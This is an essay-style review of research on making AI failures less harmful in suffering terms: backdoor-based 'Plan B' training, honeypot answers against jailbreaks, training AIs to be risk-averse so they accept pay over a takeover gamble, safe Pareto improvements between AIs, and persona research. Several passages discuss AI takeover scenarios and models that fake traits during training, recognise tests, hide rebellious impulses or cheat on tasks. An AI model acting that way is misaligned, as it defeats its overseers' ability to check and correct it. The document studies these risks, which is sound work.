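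Stastny and his listeners discussed whether the method was simply alignment work. If it worked perfectly, the model would never give a harmful answer, which is the aim of alignment training. One person Stastny knew took the result as a sign that more ambitious alignment is possible. Another interpretation is that the model still tries to misbehave when it sees the trigger, and the training has only changed what it does when it misbehaves. Stastny was sympathetic to the first view but undecided. Under either view, the method would meet Gloor's definition if it reduced suffering after control had failed. But if partial influence is just an early step towards full alignment, there is less need for separate fail-safe specialists.

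Stastny thought this happened because the first stage had trained the models not to refuse when they saw the trigger, but had put little pressure on them to make their answers useful. He expected that repeating both stages many times would train them to aim for useful answers, and that Plan B would then stop working. If the same is true of a superintelligence, this kind of training is most likely to work on an AI that is indifferent to suffering, such as a paperclip maximiser, and least likely to work on a SignFlip AI, whose goal is whatever people hate most.

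*Training with Honeypots*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a similar idea. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers. The researchers wrote answers that automated safety checkers often flag as harmful but that have little practical use, and included them in safety training. On average, across several models, defences and attacks, this reduced both the number of successful attacks and the usefulness of the harmful-looking answers that remained. The models kept their performance on normal tasks. The result is better than Plan B's in one respect, because Plan B made harmful answers less useful but also made refusals rarer.

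Both studies measure harmful answers to users, not suffering caused by a superintelligence. They support the modest claim that developers can sometimes make a model's failures milder, even if they don't prevent them all.

### Training AIs to avoid risk

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a coin flip between $100 and nothing, although the coin flip is worth $50 on average. Developers would still try to align the AI, but if they failed, they could pay it to cooperate.

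In the main example, an AI with *w* dollars has utility 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>. The certain $40 gives it a utility of about 0.33 and the coin flip about 0.32. However much money it has, its utility stays below 1. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining it the universe, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. The rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to the AI, and a promised $394 is worth slightly more, so it cooperates. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would demand roughly the whole universe at these odds, or half of it if it fully trusted the promise.

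This supports Gloor's claim of greater ease better than his own argument about the four conditions does. Thornley and MacAskill call risk aversion a broad target because the AI may want paperclips or almost anything else, as long as it avoids large gambles. The exact degree of risk aversion also matters little. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which might still be cheap for a superintelligence's work. Developers can also calculate the right answer to every training gamble, but it is often hard to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction.

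The deal fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may be that confident, but hope that deals with weaker ones will help people align their successors. An ambitious AI could also fake risk aversion during training. Another problem bears directly on suffering, because a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to wipe out humanity to avoid a tiny risk of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

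People can safely train AIs only on small gambles, while a takeover would be an enormous one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then offered it imaginary gambles with astronomical stakes. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%. The researchers conclude that risk aversion doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

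In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in words and trained four models to behave like it. The models never saw the test's format during training. When the researchers changed that format, for instance by replacing percentages with words such as "likely", the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time. With earlier training methods, the Qwen models did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the two Gemma models, however, the earlier methods worked as well or better. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

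Developers who wanted this trait would have to work against a recent trend. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that newer models mostly choose the option with the highest average payoff, while older ones were often more cautious. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more risk-averse, so the trend isn't inevitable. The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

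### Whether risk aversion conflicts with Gloor's advice

Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to have rapidly diminishing returns to resources, while Gloor warned against uncontrolled AIs that are easy to satisfy. Neither essay discusses this conflict, so readers have to infer from the two arguments how serious it is.

There is no conflict as long as the AI accepts payment and people stay in control. An AI with $394, or even a few million dollars, can't run astronomical numbers of suffering minds. Thornley and MacAskill even hope to take advantage of the willingness to compromise that Gloor saw in paperclip protectors.

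The conflict appears if the AI takes over anyway. Once the AI in the main example had $2,000, unlimited further wealth would raise its utility by only about two billionths. It would gain more from reducing its chance of losing everything by one in a hundred million. If it controlled galaxies, it could spend nearly all of them on defence and on simulating possible enemies, as a paperclip protector would.

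In the earlier invented example, the protector caused twenty times as much suffering as the maximiser. If that ratio held here, risk-aversion training would reduce expected suffering only if it cut the probability of a takeover by more than a factor of twenty, for instance from 40% to below 2%. A much smaller reduction would be enough if the risk-averse AI stayed on Earth, or if its simulations contained few minds that could suffer. Someone mainly worried about extinction would welcome any reduction, so they could disagree with someone mainly worried about suffering about whether to use the training.

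## Reception among effective altruists and the institute's later strategy

Gloor wanted FRI to judge each kind of AI safety work separately instead of judging the field as a whole. Suppose one kind of safety research prevents 10 units of suffering and another kind adds 9. A group that looks only at the total will conclude that safety work hardly matters, because it prevents just 1 unit on net, while a group that funds only the first kind will prevent 10. Gloor expected more research to reveal further distinctions like this.

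### Early uptake and objections

Max Daniel and Kaj Sotala, the first people to take up the idea, had both helped with the essay. Gloor thanks Daniel for contributing ideas and Sotala for comments. In his 2017 talk in Boston, Daniel referred listeners to the essay for serious thoughts on which safety work to do first. The paper by Sotala and Gloor came out the same year in the journal *Informatica*, and Sotala later discussed it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. The talk and the paper are about s-risks in general, so people interested in them weren't necessarily interested in fail-safe measures.

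Daniel spent much of the talk answering objections he expected. One was that it is absurd to worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when people can't even travel to Mars. Daniel had at first reacted this way too. He answered that people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, so they underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. He also denied that the argument was a version of Pascal's wager, in which hell is so terrible that people should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. He said concern about s-risks rests on two technologies that are plausible on independent grounds, superintelligence and artificial minds that can feel.

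Another objection was that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that someone would have to want it. Daniel agreed that such a wish is very unlikely, but thought suffering could also arise by accident or through conflict. The first artificial minds able to suffer might have no way to tell anyone. AIs competing for resources might cause suffering that none of them wanted, as people do in most wars.

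Daniel concluded that anyone who worries about extinction caused by AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof, because both depend on the same technologies. This goes too far, because an AI could kill everyone without creating any digital minds. For a takeover to lead to an s-risk, the AI would usually also have to expand into space, have a use for other minds, and build minds that can suffer. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, only one takeover in eight would lead to an s-risk. Controlled AIs with bad goals would add to the total risk, but it is still reasonable to doubt these further steps.

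Daniel made a more modest case that people can do something about s-risks. He argued that some AI safety and policy work already helps, and that better international cooperation might make conflict less likely. Disaster shelters and pandemic prevention make extinction less likely but do little to change what happens if humanity survives, so they compete with s-risk work for money. Daniel answered the worry that s-risks are too strange to attract support by saying that nearly everyone had dismissed the risks of superintelligence ten years earlier. That example shows that a strange idea can win support, though many never do.

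Gloor later criticised the early work on s-risks. He and his colleagues had started from what would be worst according to their values and then looked for ways it could happen, which can easily lead people to overrate the risks they find. They also had to forecast further ahead than most effective altruists do, because they needed to predict how the world would develop after people built very powerful AI.

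Gloor argues that an agent keeps pursuing its goals in many different circumstances, so anyone who can influence the goals of the first very powerful AIs may affect the distant future without having to predict it in detail. He asks alignment researchers to watch for promising ways to reduce s-risks because they understand these systems best. He doesn't think alignment work already does enough. It may make some s-risks less likely and others, such as near misses, more likely, so its overall effect is hard to determine and probably smaller than that of targeted work. He would like effective altruists to support both alignment and targeted work.

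### Finnveden's backup plans

The researcher Lukas Finnveden came to similar questions from a broader moral starting point. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), he asks what traits people would want powerful AIs to have if people failed to align them and they took over, and how anyone could influence those traits beforehand. One desirable trait is a lack of spite, meaning the AI doesn't value frustrating others' wishes for its own sake. Another is diminishing returns to resources, which Thornley and MacAskill later proposed as a training target. He favours such traits because they would leave humans, aliens or other AIs better off by their own standards.

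He also hopes that a misaligned AI might leave humans a small utopia. The AI would give up very little by doing so, because the solar system holds only a tiny fraction of the resources within its reach. Treating AIs well now might make this outcome more likely if they have absorbed a sense of justice. But it would not satisfy someone who prioritizes reducing suffering, because an AI could leave Earth in peace and still fill other galaxies with suffering minds. An AI without spite would not be deliberately cruel to those minds, but it could still make them suffer as a means to its other goals.

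Finnveden suggests studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's character. For example, models trained only on zero-sum games might become spiteful. Developers could train a model directly to behave well in test situations, but this behaviour might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. As a last resort, they could train several models in different ways and release the one that does best in tests. Finnveden warns that this would probably fail because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

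This gives some support to Gloor's claim that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than full alignment. Finnveden thinks nobody would get something as complex as human values without a highly targeted search, whereas a lack of spite might be common under some training methods. He still considers all these plans much worse than successful alignment. He estimates that the ability to influence many such traits makes the research perhaps three times as exciting, not a hundred times.

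### Conflict between AIs

The institute behind Gloor's essay, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), began in July 2013 as a volunteer project with no expenses and spent about $28,000 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Gloor had listed warfare as just one of several ways an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering, but preventing conflict between powerful AIs later became a main subject of CLR's research. On its *Research* page, CLR describes its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, as still influential.

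This work is fail-safe in Gloor's sense because it can reduce the harm if misaligned AIs come into conflict, though it doesn't prevent alignment from failing. It can also help if alignment succeeds, since an aligned AI might still have to deal with a hostile one.

CLR's main proposal is the "safe Pareto improvement", or SPI. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads this work at CLR, describes an SPI in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. He gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either learns of the other's commitment. Suppose there are 100 units, and a war would destroy 40 and leave the winner with 60. If each AI has an even chance of winning, each can expect 30 units.

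With an SPI, the AIs agree in advance to simulate the war and accept the result. Each still demands 60 units and has an even chance of winning, but the winner now gets all 100, so each can expect 50. They don't have to agree on a fair division, and the loser is no worse off than after a real war. The agreement also avoids the suffering the war would have caused, provided the simulation is simple enough not to contain suffering minds.

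However, an AI that expects to settle its disputes by simulation may demand more. Suppose it raises its demand from 60 units to 80, then meets an opponent that wants 40 and refuses to simulate wars. The two may fight a real war when they could have made a deal. To prevent this, some researchers want an AI to make the demands it would have made if it had known its opponent would refuse to simulate. DiGiovanni isn't yet sure whether this condition is necessary.

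Surrogate goals are another kind of SPI, meant to defend against threats. The designers make an AI care slightly more about something harmless than about its original goal, so that an extortionist will threaten the harmless thing instead. If the extortionist carries out the threat, no one suffers. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Gloor also thanks for ideas, proposed this in unpublished work at the institute in 2016. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Tobias Baumann with publishing the first post on the idea and naming it in 2017, and notes that Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

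DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, which limits how much this research can achieve. If they would do so in 90% of serious conflicts, even perfect work could help only in the other 10%. The research therefore concentrates on early mistakes that could rule out SPIs later. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people. But a misaligned AI might abuse the exception, so developers would need a way to make sure the new goal was a surrogate.

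The plans for 2027 follow the same reasoning. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) wants the AIs that CLR can influence to use SPIs, and the agents they bargain with to be willing to take part. Early decision-makers could make either impossible, especially if AI companies pay little attention to SPIs. CLR is still asking experts for feedback and may change its priorities.

### From conflict to malevolent personas

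In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) turned most of its research effort to experiments on language models. Its *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. CLR therefore wanted to become known for one area of research that these groups would recognise as useful, and chose personas.

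A persona is a group of character traits that tend to go together. Language models learn many personas from human writing, and later training strengthens one of them, the helpful assistant. CLR researchers think this may explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to show one bad trait can bring out a whole malicious character. Some of these researchers helped discover the effect.

In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it would prefer any misaligned AIs to be indifferent rather than malicious, cooperative rather than uncooperative, and inclined to stay on Earth rather than go into space. This is Gloor's idea of making failure less bad, applied to a different main danger. Gloor worried most about a morally indifferent AI, and Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the risk. CLR is now mainly concerned with the deliberate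 creation of suffering, as a weapon in a conflict or out of sadism, spite or a wish to punish. Even complete success against malicious personas would not prevent the suffering an indifferent AI could cause, such as that of a paperclip maximiser's workers.

CLR's methods include "inoculation prompting", in which researchers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In a toy experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction told the model always to speak Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,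 found that it helped when models learned to cheat on tasks. However, according to CLR's research page, prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

Persona work that keeps a malicious character from forming may prevent an AI from becoming misaligned, or at least make it less cruel if it does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* states that the work probably reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. That makes it easier for people with different values to support, but harder to distinguish from ordinary alignment research.

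The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has decided to narrow this work to malevolent personas and will publish a new agenda, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The narrower focus is closer to Gloor's advice to work on the failures that would cause the most suffering. Most of the persona papers CLR published in the first half of 2026 were about how to teach a model some traits and not others, which is useful for almost any kind of safety work.

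### Whether personas would survive in a superintelligence

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock argues that training a good persona won't make a superintelligence safe. Bostock is criticizing Anthropic's approach, but the argument also matters for CLR's. A language model's training data describes many kinds of people but includes no examples of a real superintelligence. If developers make the model far more capable by training it on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems, it will have to extrapolate how its persona would think and act at that level. Humans develop their values through a very different process, so Bostock expects the AI to end up with different values, and thinks that even small differences could ruin the future.

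Commenters on the essay disagreed. One expected that becoming superintelligent wouldn't suddenly change the motives a model had acquired in training, but warned that a model might hide rebellious impulses until it was powerful enough to act on them. Another pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another suggestion was to use personas only to produce trustworthy AI researchers at about the human level, who could then help align their successors.

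CLR's researchers accept part of the criticism. They admit that a superintelligence might have an alien character, or that strong training might produce certain traits whatever persona the developers chose. They call their research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful AIs will resemble today's, and are pursuing it because they know of nothing else they could test now that is much more likely to apply to future systems.

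Bostock's argument is weaker against CLR's aim than against Anthropic's, because it concerns an AI that must have almost exactly the right values, while CLR mainly needs one that isn't malicious. While learning mathematics, a superintelligence could lose most of its human values without becoming cruel. But it might become spiteful if its training rewarded harming rivals, and a kind persona learned earlier might not prevent this. CLR has studied whether training on competitive games makes models spiteful, but had not published the results when it wrote its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

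### Is the work still neglected?

Gloor called fail-safe work neglected in 2016. A year later, Daniel knew of no effective altruist organisation other than FRI that explicitly focused on s-risks, though he thought some work at other AI safety groups also helped. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on them too. Both organisations are small. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, the Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000 to support its work in 2026. CLR sought $400,000 to meet its budget for that year.

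About two and a half full-time researchers work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2026, according to *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR says this shortage has held back progress, and it ran a four-week online course in August to attract more people. Only one of CLR's eight summer fellows worked on SPIs, compared with six on personas.

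In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that AI could greatly increase suffering, and that AI governance has concentrated instead on subjects such as security, economic disruption, fairness and existential risk. Many of the dangers it lists, such as misuse, conflict and the concentration of power, could arise while people still control their AIs. The essay is therefore better evidence that policymakers neglect suffering than that researchers neglect fail-safe measures.

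Some methods that could make failures milder now attract much more attention. CLR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up its work on emergent misalignment. Other groups have developed risk-averse training and decoy answers without making suffering their main concern. A new researcher would therefore find many colleagues studying how traits spread through a model, but far fewer working on SPIs or on what could make an AI sadistic. Gloor's claim of neglect still holds for work that people choose specifically because it could prevent suffering, but not for every method that might prevent it.
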